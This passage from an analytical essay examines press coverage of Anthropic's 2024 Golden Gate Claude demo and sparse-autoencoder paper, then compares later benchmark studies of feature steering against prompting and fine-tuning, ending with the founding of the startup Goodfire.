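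Roose did not mention the bridge. Perrigo mentioned it only in a quotation from Anthropic saying that single neurons might respond to semicolons, burritos or the Golden Gate Bridge. Axios and GZERO named the bridge feature only to list the features near it, such as those for Alcatraz and the film *Vertigo*. Of these five articles, only VentureBeat's reported that the steered model had claimed to be the bridge. A funder who read about the research in TIME or the Times that week would have learned about features and the hopes for safety, but not about the bridge feature.

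The table compares six of the articles. Its last column refers to the five claims set out earlier: (1) a feature exists, (2) changing it changes the output in line with its label, (3) steering is reliable and harmless, (4) the known features cover what matters for safety, and (5) a dangerous behaviour is absent or blocked.

| Article | Date in 2024 | Strongest statement about safety | Limits reported | Independent researcher | Claims conveyed |
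|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | 21 May | With a lot more progress, researchers might be able to tell safe models from those that only appear safe | Missing features; cost; no proof yet that features can improve safety | None | 1 and 2, with hopes for 3 and 5 |
| VentureBeat | 21 May | The work could eventually bring us closer to AI we can trust | Early research; missing features | None | 1 and 2 |
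| Roose, The New York Times | By 23 May | Companies could control their models more effectively | Missing features; cost; inner workings still unexplained | Jacob Andreas, MIT | 1 and 2, with hopes for 3 |
| Axios | 24 May | Guardrails might become more reliable | Missing features; cost; each model may need its own catalogue | None | 1 and 2, with hopes for 3 |
| GZERO Media | After Roose | Companies may soon have much more control | None | Andreas, quoted from the Times | 1 and 2, with hopes for 3 soon |
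| Gizmodo | After 21 May | None | Anthropic's possible business motives | None | 1 |

None of the six articles reported claim 5 as an achievement, and those that discussed coverage made clear that claim 4 was false.

Six articles can show what some widely read outlets told their readers, but not how the press as a whole reported the paper and the demo. A systematic content analysis would have several people code every article from a fixed period by the same rules. These six are not a random sample, and they lean towards American outlets writing in English. Even if they were random, the lack of any claim of a guarantee in them would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with up to 39 per cent of all articles making one. The articles also can't show what readers remembered. A funder may have seen only a headline, or skipped the press and read the paper.

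### The departures from OpenAI

Roose added context that was not in the paper. He wrote that two senior safety researchers had left OpenAI the week before, amid conflict with executives over whether the company was doing enough to make its products safe. He also described growing resistance to the idea that AI poses much risk. His next paragraph began "But this week" and introduced Anthropic's result as good news.

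The timing was accurate and the contrast does not misstate what Anthropic found, but it gives readers a second reason to think well of the company. An article about features in a language model became partly about which laboratory takes safety seriously. An investor or a job applicant could act on that impression without forming a view on whether features will lead to a safety guarantee.

Roose ended his article by reporting that Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, said opening the black boxes even slightly could let companies, regulators and the public "feel more confident that these systems can be controlled". This is more about confidence than control, and people can feel more confident long before the evidence justifies it. But the sentence follows several paragraphs of caveats, so readers who reached it had already learned how much was missing.

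### Did the press overread the result?

The journalists did not announce a safety guarantee in these articles. Perrigo came closest, but his strongest sentence was a quotation from Olah with two conditions: researchers would have to "really understand" the systems, and that would take a lot of progress. The journalists did go beyond Anthropic's text in smaller ways, some of which matter.

The most important discrepancy is in Perrigo's account of the unsafe code feature. He wrote that stimulating it made Claude write code with a security flaw, and that suppressing it made Claude write harmless code. In the experiment Templeton and colleagues describe in the paper, the harmless code came from the model without steering. Perrigo also wrote that the researchers could alter the model's behaviour by suppressing features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation. In most of the paper's examples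 with such features, the researchers turned the feature up and the model behaved worse.

The direction matters because turning up the scam feature until Claude writes a scam supports only claim 2. A developer who wants a safer model needs to know whether turning the feature down prevents scams, and whether the model can still recognise a scam afterwards. TIME readers could easily have thought Anthropic had already tested this. The paper contained a few results in the helpful direction, such as the honesty feature that made Claude admit it could not forget a word, but Perrigo did not use them.

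Perrigo and GZERO Media also made the benefits sound closer. GZERO wrote that AI companies "will soon have much more control over their creations" if the hopes are borne out, and cited Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. Andreas gave no timing in the quoted remarks, and Roose had summarised his view as a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. GZERO also wrote that Anthropic's blog post disclosed 10 million features, but the post gives only "millions", and the 10 million figure is in Roose's Times article. GZERO seems to have shortened that article and dropped its hedges. Perrigo wrote that the findings could "soon" benefit Anthropic's safety work, but the statement he quoted in support gives no date either.

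VentureBeat exaggerated the novelty by writing that researchers had glimpsed the inner workings of the AI mind "for the first time", although the same article described Anthropic's earlier work on a small model. Anthropic made the narrower but still bold claim that this was the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. Axios quoted that phrase. Roose was more cautious than Anthropic, writing that its team was "among the first" to apply such techniques to a full-size model.

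### How much came from Anthropic itself

The word "breakthrough" is harder to trace. Roose wrote that the team had announced "what they called a major breakthrough", and Perrigo and GZERO also attributed the word or the claim to Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic instead called the work "a significant advance" and "an important milestone". Journalists also had material beyond the announcement, which offered a separate policy memo. Gizmodo quoted from a memo on the findings, and Perrigo quoted a summary containing sentences that do not appear in the announcement. One of them calls manipulating features "a promising avenue for directly impacting the safety of AI models".

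If Anthropic gave reporters bolder wording than it put in its announcement, then Anthropic, not the reporters who repeated it, is responsible for some of the optimism. The same is true of what its researchers said in interviews. Olah told Perrigo that interpretability had long been on "its own island", with only a distant hope of a connection to safety, and added, "I think that's no longer true." Templeton and colleagues had stated in the paper that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. These statements can both be right if Olah meant that the team had at last found features worth testing for safety purposes, but most TIME readers would probably have understood him to mean more.

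Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly told Perrigo that being able to intervene on the model suggested progress towards an X-ray or an MRI of it. But the interventions showed only that researchers could change the model's output, whereas a scan is useful because it shows what is inside. Perrigo printed the comparison without comment from anyone outside the company.

Two outlets were more sceptical of Anthropic. Gizmodo warned that the company, like other for-profit companies, could have business reasons for presenting its research as it did, and pointed out that anyone could read the paper and judge it. The announcement gives this suspicion some support, because Anthropic used it to advertise jobs on the team and to say that Claude had a "best-in-industry safety profile", which has little to do with dictionary learning. Roose wrote that nothing guarantees AI companies would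 use what they learn to make their systems safer.

The articles could also exaggerate the dangers. Axios ended by warning that people with bad intentions could adjust the same features to make models more harmful. It left out the answer Anthropic had already given in its announcement, that ordinary users of Claude cannot alter its features and that people with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards by much simpler methods.

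### The caveats that reached readers

Anthropic ended its announcement by cautioning that it had not yet found most of the model's features, did not know how the model uses the ones it had found, and had not yet shown that any of them could improve safety.

Perrigo, Roose, VentureBeat and Axios all reported the first caveat, that many features were missing, and Axios quoted a sentence from the paper in which the researchers admit they have no estimate of how many features there are. Only Roose clearly reported the second, writing that even a full list of features would not explain the model's inner workings. Only Perrigo reported the third.

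The third caveat matters most to anyone interested in safety guarantees, because a complete list of features would still be of little use if nobody could make a model safer with it. The article that promised the most about safety was therefore also the only one of the six to tell readers that this benefit was unproven. VentureBeat ended with Anthropic's words "but the work has really just begun" and left out the next sentences, which explain what was left to do.

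Where each article put its caveats may also have affected what readers learned. Perrigo's come in the second-to-last paragraph, after the unsafe code example, the MRI and the prospect of catching a deceptive AI. Someone who read only the first half would have seen claims 2 and 3 with no warning about either. VentureBeat put its main caveat in the fourth paragraph, where more people would see it. Nobody has published reading figures for these articles, so the effect of the order is a guess.

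The six articles include only one outside researcher, Andreas, who Roose wrote had reviewed a summary of the research. No article in the table reported Stephen Casper's complaint about the missing comparison with existing methods, or any similar criticism. Reporters on a deadline could hardly have been expected to find a long post on a specialist forum, but their readers learned only that features were expensive to find, not that simpler methods might do the same job. For a funder choosing between research programmes, the missing comparison may matter more than the cost.

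Roose reported Olah's view that finding every feature in the largest models would be too expensive for all but the richest AI companies. A philanthropist might conclude from this that a grant could not buy much, while someone thinking of backing a startup might conclude that cheaper methods would be valuable. None of the six articles discussed investors or grants for interpretability.

### After the public had talked to the bridge

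The bridge became more prominent in coverage after people had used the demo. The New York Times podcast Hard Fork released the episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* on 31 May 2024, with the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson as a guest. According to the episode description, the experiment that made Claude obsessed with the bridge "represents a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work". Anthropic had been more cautious when it launched the demo, writing that finding and altering features made it more confident that it was "beginning to understand" how such models work.

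The clearest case of someone reading a guarantee into the research comes from a laboratory blog, not from a journalist. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (28 May 2024) said that the paper presents the technique as "super important to guarantee safety in these models". Templeton and colleagues had expressed only a long-term hope that features could help in ensuring safety. The post also said that the demo had been online for a few days, although it lasted about 24 hours. Its author worried that someone might use the technique to make a model favour a politician. So a reader with scientific training and no apparent wish to promote Anthropic still thought the company had made a claim about guarantees, though one blog post cannot show how common this misreading was.

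### Retellings in 2025 and 2026

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic announced two papers that traced how features work together in circuits. In his TIME article about them, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo used the earlier Golden Gate Bridge experiment to illustrate what a feature is. He wrote that Anthropic had boosted the bridge feature and that the model brought up the bridge in its answers until the boost was reversed. He made no safety claim about that experiment, but he linked the new research to hopes for safety and reported Olah's wish that a complete account of a model's algorithms might one day reveal whether it is lying.

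Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, reported the same two papers for Fortune without mentioning the bridge or the 2024 demo. Like the earlier coverage, his article announces a breakthrough in the headline, says in the second sentence that it has important implications for safety, and leaves the limits to the end. The new method only approximated what happens inside Claude, missed the attention mechanism by which the model weighs different parts of its input, and took an expert several hours to apply to a prompt of a few dozen words. TIME and the Times had told their readers about a breakthrough into the black box ten months earlier, and Kahn's article doesn't explain how the new one relates to it.

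Kahn also gave a commercial reason to care about interpretability, which the articles of May 2024 had mostly left out. He wrote that some businesses hesitate to use language models because nobody understands them, and that better understanding might make companies more willing. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its brochure for business customers, where it says that interpretability techniques promise an audit trail for a model's outputs. An investor who accepts this argument can hope for a return without any progress on claim 5, because a bank may want an explanation of a decision even if it isn't worried about a deceptive AI.

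Batson told Kahn that "in another year or two" researchers would know more about how models think than about how people think. Eleven months later, The New Yorker ran a long feature by Gideon Lewis-Kraus called "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either". In an interview broadcast by Texas Public Radio (2026) on 18 February, the host said that Lewis-Kraus had spent months inside the company, and asked how well the people building Claude understand it. The New Yorker's headline resembles TIME's from May 2024, which began with nobody knowing how AI systems work but went on to mention a discovery that could change that.

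Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, published the most careful retelling, and one of the latest, on 17 October 2026 in an article about an essay by the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata. It presented the amplification of the bridge feature as a test of cause and effect, which keeps claim 2 separate from claim 1. It then reported that Anthropic had acknowledged at the time that mapping the model's concepts did not explain all its computations or, by itself, show an improvement in safety. Exame also warned that making a model more readable does not prove that people can identify or prevent every dangerous behaviour, which is almost exactly claim 5.

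Exame was writing more than two years later and telling a different story, so it had less reason to stress the novelty. Perrigo's second article was also more restrained about the bridge than his first had been about the paper. With so few accounts, this might be chance. But journalists might plausibly attach the largest hopes to the newest results and treat older ones as background. If so, a demonstration would raise expectations most in its first few weeks, when few independent tests exist.

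One retrospective does connect optimism with money. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that "spirits were high" after researchers extracted features from a model with 512 neurons, and that tens of millions of dollars then went into the field. The breakthrough it describes is the 2023 work, which came before Golden Gate Claude. The post doesn't name the funders or date the payments, so it is better evidence of how people remember the period than of what caused the spending.

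According to the same post, the mood had turned pessimistic by 2024 or 2025 because methods that worked on simple models failed on real ones. That is too harsh for May 2024, when Anthropic did extract readable features from a commercial model. But the post's more specific complaint is that when researchers tried to use features for practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well. Reporters writing the first news articles had no way to check this.

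## Measured tests of steering since the demo

*Evaluating feature steering*, which Anthropic published on 25 October 2024, five months after the demo, tested steering on a much larger scale. It examined three questions that the demo could not answer: whether steering reliably changes a model's scores on standard tests, whether it damages the model's other abilities, and whether the text that activates a feature predicts what the feature does. The first two questions make up claim 3.

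### Anthropic's test of 29 features

The team took 29 features from the largest of its three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, but not the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as ageism, racism, gender roles and left-wing ideologies. A few covered other topics, including refusals, agreement and Asian food.

The team gave the model four multiple-choice tests with each feature turned up or down. Two measured capability: MMLU, which covers many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. BBQ measured whether the model relied on stereotypes in nine areas, including age, disability and religion. The fourth measured the model's views on abortion and immigration. The model answered every question ten times so the team could estimate how often it chose each option.

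Anthropic varied the strength of steering, which it called the steering factor, from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and fell steeply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The team called the range from −5 to 5 the "sweet spot" and was surprised that it was the same for every feature.

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives examples of steering inside and outside the range. One reuses the sentence about a nurse and the "gender bias awareness" feature from the May paper. At a factor of 5, the model again produced "she". At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

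The team then measured bias and political answers at steering factors within the sweet spot. The table gives the main results, which are for a change in factor from −5 to 5 unless noted otherwise.

| Feature | What the team measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |
| Anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
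| Anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to nearly 0 |
| Multiple perspectives | Age bias score | Down 17% (from 0 to 5) |
| Multiple perspectives | Disability bias score | Down 7% (from 0 to 5) |

At least some of these figures are percentage points, because Anthropic describes the fall in anti-immigration answers from 25 per cent to nearly zero as a decrease of 25 per cent. The bias scores probably are too, but Anthropic does not say so in the post.

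The abortion results match the features' labels. The immigration results are stranger, because the feature for opposing abortion affected immigration answers much more than the feature for immigrants taking jobs did. (According to a caption in the post, the anti-abortion feature had the largest effect on immigration answers, but by the figures in the text, three other features had slightly larger effects.) The anti-abortion feature may partly represent a broader political conservatism. Anthropic similarly suggested that the concepts behind the features may be correlated.

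The gender result would worry a developer more, because turning up the feature for gender bias awareness made the answers more biased, and it affected age bias more than gender bias. Anthropic thought the model might be overemphasising gender, or that the feature's label might be misleading. A label describes the subject of the text that activates a feature, so a user can't tell from it whether turning the feature up will increase or reduce bias.

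Steering with either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to lower bias scores in all nine areas, and "multiple perspectives" did so without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The overall reduction was modest, at about 3 per cent for "multiple perspectives". The team also picked out these two features after looking at the results for all 29, so the effect needs to be tested again on new questions. Still, this is better evidence for steering as a safety tool than anything in the May paper, because it shows steering reducing bias and measures the effect on accuracy.

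All the unwanted effects in the table happened inside the sweet spot. A developer can therefore use that range to find where the model keeps its general knowledge, but not where steering changes only what the feature's label describes.

Chance could explain some of the smaller effects. The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 pairs, and about 16 would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if steering did nothing. Chance cannot plausibly explain shifts of 20 to 50 points. Anthropic also acknowledged that its estimates were noisy, that multiple-choice questions capture little of how people use a model, and that it tested only 29 features out of millions. It concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" in outputs.

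### Are these the demo's units?

The May paper's bridge experiment clamped the feature at ten times its recorded maximum, which appears to be twice the upper end of the October post's sweet spot. That comparison is valid only if the post's steering factor is also a multiple of the maximum. The post doesn't define the factor and refers readers to the May paper for details.

The nurse example suggests that it does, because a factor of 5 had the same effect on the pronoun as a clamp of five times the maximum had in May, but the post does not confirm this.

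The two texts also describe the operation differently. In October, Anthropic described adding a constant along the feature's direction, whereas the clamp fixes the feature's value. At strengths like these, a clamp adds nearly the same amount whatever text the model is processing, so the difference hardly affects the comparison.

If the units do match, the bridge experiment ran at a strength where all 29 tested features lowered the model's exam scores. This still would not show how much steering impaired Golden Gate Claude, because the bridge feature might behave differently from those 29 and Anthropic did not announce the strength used in the public version.

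### A first comparison with prompting

A developer can tell a model how to answer instead of steering it. Durmus reports a small comparison using five instructions on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition.

The abortion prompts moved the share of anti-abortion answers across a range of 70 points (12.8 to 83 per cent) and the share of anti-immigration answers across 35 points (16.3 to 51.5 per cent), so the effect on the unintended topic was about half as large. The anti-abortion feature moved anti-immigration answers across 21.6 points and anti-abortion answers across 50, a ratio of 43 per cent. By this rough measure, the prompts were about as imprecise as the feature, and they moved the intended answers further.

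Oddly, prompting the model to oppose abortion strongly produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68 per cent) than prompting it to oppose abortion in general (83 per cent). Durmus concluded that neither method was clearly better and that the choice probably depends on the use. The comparison covers only two topics and includes no exam scores for the prompted model.

Steering that only matches prompting is still disappointing for anyone hoping to sell it, because writing a prompt takes almost no effort, while feature steering requires a trained SAE and access to the model's internal activity.

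### AxBench: 500 concepts instead of one

Three months later, Wu, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published a far bigger comparison, *AxBench* (2025). They used Google's small open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and an existing public collection of SAEs for them.

The task resembles the bridge demo. The model has to bring up a given concept while it answers an ordinary request. For each of 500 concepts, the team took ten requests and tried 14 steering strengths, using half of the requests to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. A language model acted as judge and gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it included the concept (*C*), how well it related to the request (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

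$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, *S* is zero. A perfect answer scores 2, and an answer that includes the concept awkwardly but is otherwise perfect scores 1.5. An answer that discusses a bridge fluently but ignores the question scores 0.

Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. Another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, and the team put it before the request. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615. Difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between the model's average activity on text with and without the concept, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165.

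An answer with no zero on any of the three criteria scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers mentioned the concept, addressed the request and stayed readable, even minimally. By the same reasoning, at least 45 per cent of the prompted answers did.

SAE steering trailed prompting by much more than it trailed difference-in-means, the simple steering method. When Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, prompting had a 94.5 per cent win rate against the SAE, and difference-in-means had 58.7 per cent. Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the SAE's scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. If this continued, steering would be even less competitive on a model like Claude, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

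Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs scored poorly partly because of their feature labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where a language model had written them automatically. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. But the choice of concepts favored SAEs. All 500 came from the SAEs' own list of features, so each had a matching feature. A developer who starts with a concept may find no feature for it, which is the coverage problem of claim 4.

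Better labels alone might not have helped much. In one variant, the team used labelled examples to pick the feature that best distinguished passages with the concept from passages without it. This raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering score did not improve (0.157 against 0.165), so a feature can evidently be very good at recognising a concept but bad at producing it.

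### Rebuilding the demo on an open model

AxBench's results were hard to reconcile with the success of Golden Gate Claude. Another group therefore tried to reproduce the demo openly with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering it toward the Eiffel Tower instead of the Golden Gate Bridge.

They found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, with a recorded maximum of 4.77. The range they took from Anthropic's paper, five to ten times that maximum, would be a steering strength of about 24 to 48. But almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish, and even lower values were hard to set. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and gave repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

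To find a better setting, the group ran 50 requests at many strengths and scored the outputs using the three AxBench ratings and a newer judge. The best strength was about twice the feature's recorded maximum, or about half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer. The usable range around it was narrow, and beyond that range the model stopped mentioning the tower and repeated the letter E.

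At the best steering strength, answers to 400 requests averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the request and 0.78 for fluency, but only 0.44 overall. The unsteered model scored 1.67 overall when given a short instruction always to refer to the Eiffel Tower. Putting the three steered averages into the formula for the overall score would give about 1.0, but the formula applies to each answer separately. Since an answer without a zero scores at least 1 overall, at least 56 per cent of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one measure, though not all on the same one, which is why the separate averages look tolerable.

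Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, produced more mentions of the tower than adding a fixed amount, without harming the other ratings. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma. Making the model's word choices less random and penalising repetition improved fluency. Steering eight features in four layers at once worked barely better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant. The results were more favourable to SAEs than AxBench's, but prompting still worked better.

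It is unclear why steering worked at ten times the feature's maximum in Claude when Llama's limit was so much lower. Claude may be more robust because it is larger, or the bridge feature may have been unusually suitable. Strengths from different models may also not be comparable, because a multiple of a feature's own maximum does not measure the size of the push relative to the rest of the activation vector. Llama's Eiffel Tower feature reached about a third of the vector's typical length, so doubling it was already a large push. To take an invented figure, if the bridge feature's maximum were only 5 per cent of that length in Claude, ten times the maximum would be half the length, about the same relative push as the best setting in Llama.

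### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had steered the wrong features. They separated input features, which mainly respond to words in the text, from output features, which mainly promote words in the answer. One of their input features is active on the word "primary". Turning it far up made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with an output feature for hair, at a suitable strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

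To find output features, the team first listed the 20 words that each feature's direction promotes most. They then turned the feature up on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checked whether the model became more likely to produce one of those words. This takes one run of the model and no labelled examples. Features that did well on this test rarely responded to the same words in the input, and they appeared mostly in the later layers.

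Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma, keeping only features with a high output score. The table compares their results with the original ones at two layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
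| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, high output scores only (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The last row is about three times the original SAE result, but selection explains only part of this. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test without selection, they also got higher scores than the original, possibly because they had drawn different requests or because the judge was inconsistent. Compared with that repeat, selection improved the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The last row also leaves out concepts whose features failed the output test, while the other methods had to handle all 500, so the higher average doesn't help a developer who needs to steer one of the missing concepts.

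Even so, the main finding fits the earlier evidence. Anthropic had warned in October 2024 that it chose features by the text that activates them, which does not guarantee a matching effect on the output. In AxBench, better detectors were not better at steering. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to have done both well, which Arad and colleagues' results suggest is uncommon.

Later work strengthened the case for SAEs but did not change the ranking. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered with a single feature related to reasoning and gradually reduced the steering strength during the answer to avoid endless repetition. This method beat difference-in-means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. But Xie compared the effect to adding a guiding token to the text, which is close to what a prompt does.

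*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three open models to test whether features that are easier to interpret also steer better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) summarises the answer as "some correlation", which was clearest in SAEs that keep few features active at once. Its own experiments gave little sign that this kind of sparsity matters much.

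Jørgensen and Hansen wrote the most direct reply to AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with the tags people attach to questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several subjects, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

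This is a real improvement, but the comparison slightly favors SAEs. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which had harder labels. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only tags with at least 50 examples and the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result covers common topics with well-matched features. Prompting still performed best overall. They called feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage", less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

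### Counting the damage

AxBench tests whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant, but not whether the model has become worse at mathematics or easier to misuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the latest and broadest comparison, adds these tests. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measures eleven side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. The combined side effect is the average of the eleven measures, each rescaled to its full range, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

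By October 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. The best example, A-PSR, learns a direction from examples and adjusts the steering strength at each token. It raised the concept rating on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but had a combined side effect of 0.12. Yang and colleagues found that, across both models, any steering method that expressed the concept better than their main prompting method also did more damage. Stronger steering generally did more damage, whichever method they used.

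Steering also transferred less well than prompting to other languages. On the smaller Gemma, prompting kept its full benefit when requests switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while difference-in-means kept 46 per cent. The steered models usually still mentioned the concept, but their answers became less relevant and less fluent. The comparison excludes both SAE methods because they raised the overall score by less than 0.1 in English.

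Yang and colleagues selected SAE features in the same two ways as AxBench, so their results don't show how Arad and colleagues' output features, or Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, would perform on the wider set of side effects. The success of A-PSR isn't evidence for SAEs, because its direction comes from labelled examples of one concept. It suggests steering may become useful without the catalogue of features that the Golden Gate Claude demo showcased.

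A carefully selected SAE feature can steer a model about as well as lightweight fine-tuning on favourable concepts, but a prompt still works better. All the outside tests described here used small models, and nobody outside Anthropic can run them on Claude's internal activity. It is therefore unclear whether SAE steering works better in much larger models, as the Golden Gate Claude demo might suggest.

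Some researchers now try to predict the side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time and measures how quickly every other behaviour changes as the strength increases. The resulting table of cross-effects resembles Anthropic's table of 29 features and 11 biases, but each cell contains a slope. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) covers 300 features in Gemma-2-2B and tests whether easily computed statistics, such as how often a feature is active alongside others, can forecast a feature's side effects before it is steered. A reliable forecast would bring claim 3 closer, since a developer could reject a harmful feature without running every test on it.

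### Why the bridge could work anyway

These results are consistent with the demo. AxBench reports an average over 500 concepts with automatic labels, while Anthropic showed one feature that its researchers had picked because it was easy to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen's success with common, clearly labelled topics suggests how much picking such a feature can help.

If a team tries many features and shows only the best, a striking example can be almost inevitable. Suppose only 5 per cent of features steer well and a team tries 100 features independently. The chance that at least one steers well is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If half of all features steered well, the chance would be practically 100 per cent. One good example therefore barely helps to distinguish a method that usually fails from one that works half the time. Anthropic may have tried far fewer than 100 features, in which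 case the Golden Gate example is stronger evidence, but an observer who sees only the chosen example cannot know how many were tried.

The bridge was also easy to notice, because an ordinary model almost never mentions it when someone asks for a pretzel recipe. A few conversations are enough to reveal the effect. The changes that matter for safety are often much smaller. A user chatting with the model would not notice a rise in biased answers from 25 to 35 per cent. By a standard sample-size rule, a researcher would need roughly 340 answers with steering and 340 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

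No one measured how much steering degraded Golden Gate Claude's answers. People shared its recipe with bricks in it because the recipe was bad, but the same answer would have scored poorly for helpfulness on a benchmark. Users had no reason to ask Golden Gate Claude medical questions or check its views on immigration, so side effects like those Anthropic reported in October could have gone unnoticed.

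### How much attention the tests received

There seem to be no published figures for how many people used the demo or read the October study, so a direct comparison of their audiences isn't possible. The demo was a chatbot that anyone could try, while the study was a long post with charts and an appendix.

Specialists did notice the study. Of four papers on steering, two (Wu and colleagues, and Arad and colleagues) cite both the study and the May paper. Yang and colleagues cite only the study, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite only the May paper. This sample is tiny and unrepresentative, but in it the sobering study was cited as often as the exciting May paper.

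Before 25 October 2024, an investor assessing Anthropic's work on Claude had to rely mainly on selected examples. After January 2025, anyone who asked a specialist could have learned that SAE steering had performed far worse than a written instruction on a public benchmark.

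## Goodfire's first rounds and its steering product, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, ten weeks before Anthropic published its study of 29 features, a San Francisco startup called Goodfire announced that it had raised $7 million to build tools for understanding and steering AI models. In April 2025, about three months after AxBench, it announced another $50 million, some of it from Anthropic. Goodfire let customers do to open models roughly what Anthropic had done to Claude, so if the demo influenced any investors, Goodfire's were likely among them.

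### The founders' plans before May 2024

Goodfire's three founders started the company in June 2024, according to *Goodfire* (Mehta, 2025), a profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. Golden Gate Claude had appeared only weeks earlier, after all three had already left their jobs. Eric Ho, the chief executive, and Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, left the recruiting company RippleMatch in 2023 because they wanted to work on the risks of AI. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. He left Google in March 2024, joined South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next, and set out to start a company that would make interpretability useful.

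Five months before the demo, Ho (2023) argued in the LessWrong post *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that a safety company with venture capital could grow much faster than a charity limited by its donors. He guessed that businesses would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. The post shows that Ho was already looking for a way to fund safety work through investors, but it was a list of possible companies, so it does not show that he had chosen interpretability.

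### The first public steering tool

On 25 September 2024 Goodfire released a chat interface for steering Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The company wrote in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that most interpretability research had reached people only as papers or catalogues of features, and that it thought people had to use the technology to understand it. Golden Gate Claude had offered a similar experience for a day with one fixed feature, while Goodfire's users could choose the feature and its strength.

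The company trained an SAE on layer 19 of the model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had Claude write the labels. The interface suggested the features that had done most to produce the model's reply. In slightly simplified notation, it gave each feature this score:

$$A_i = \sum_t \frac{\partial\,(s - \bar{s})}{\partial f_{t,i}}$$

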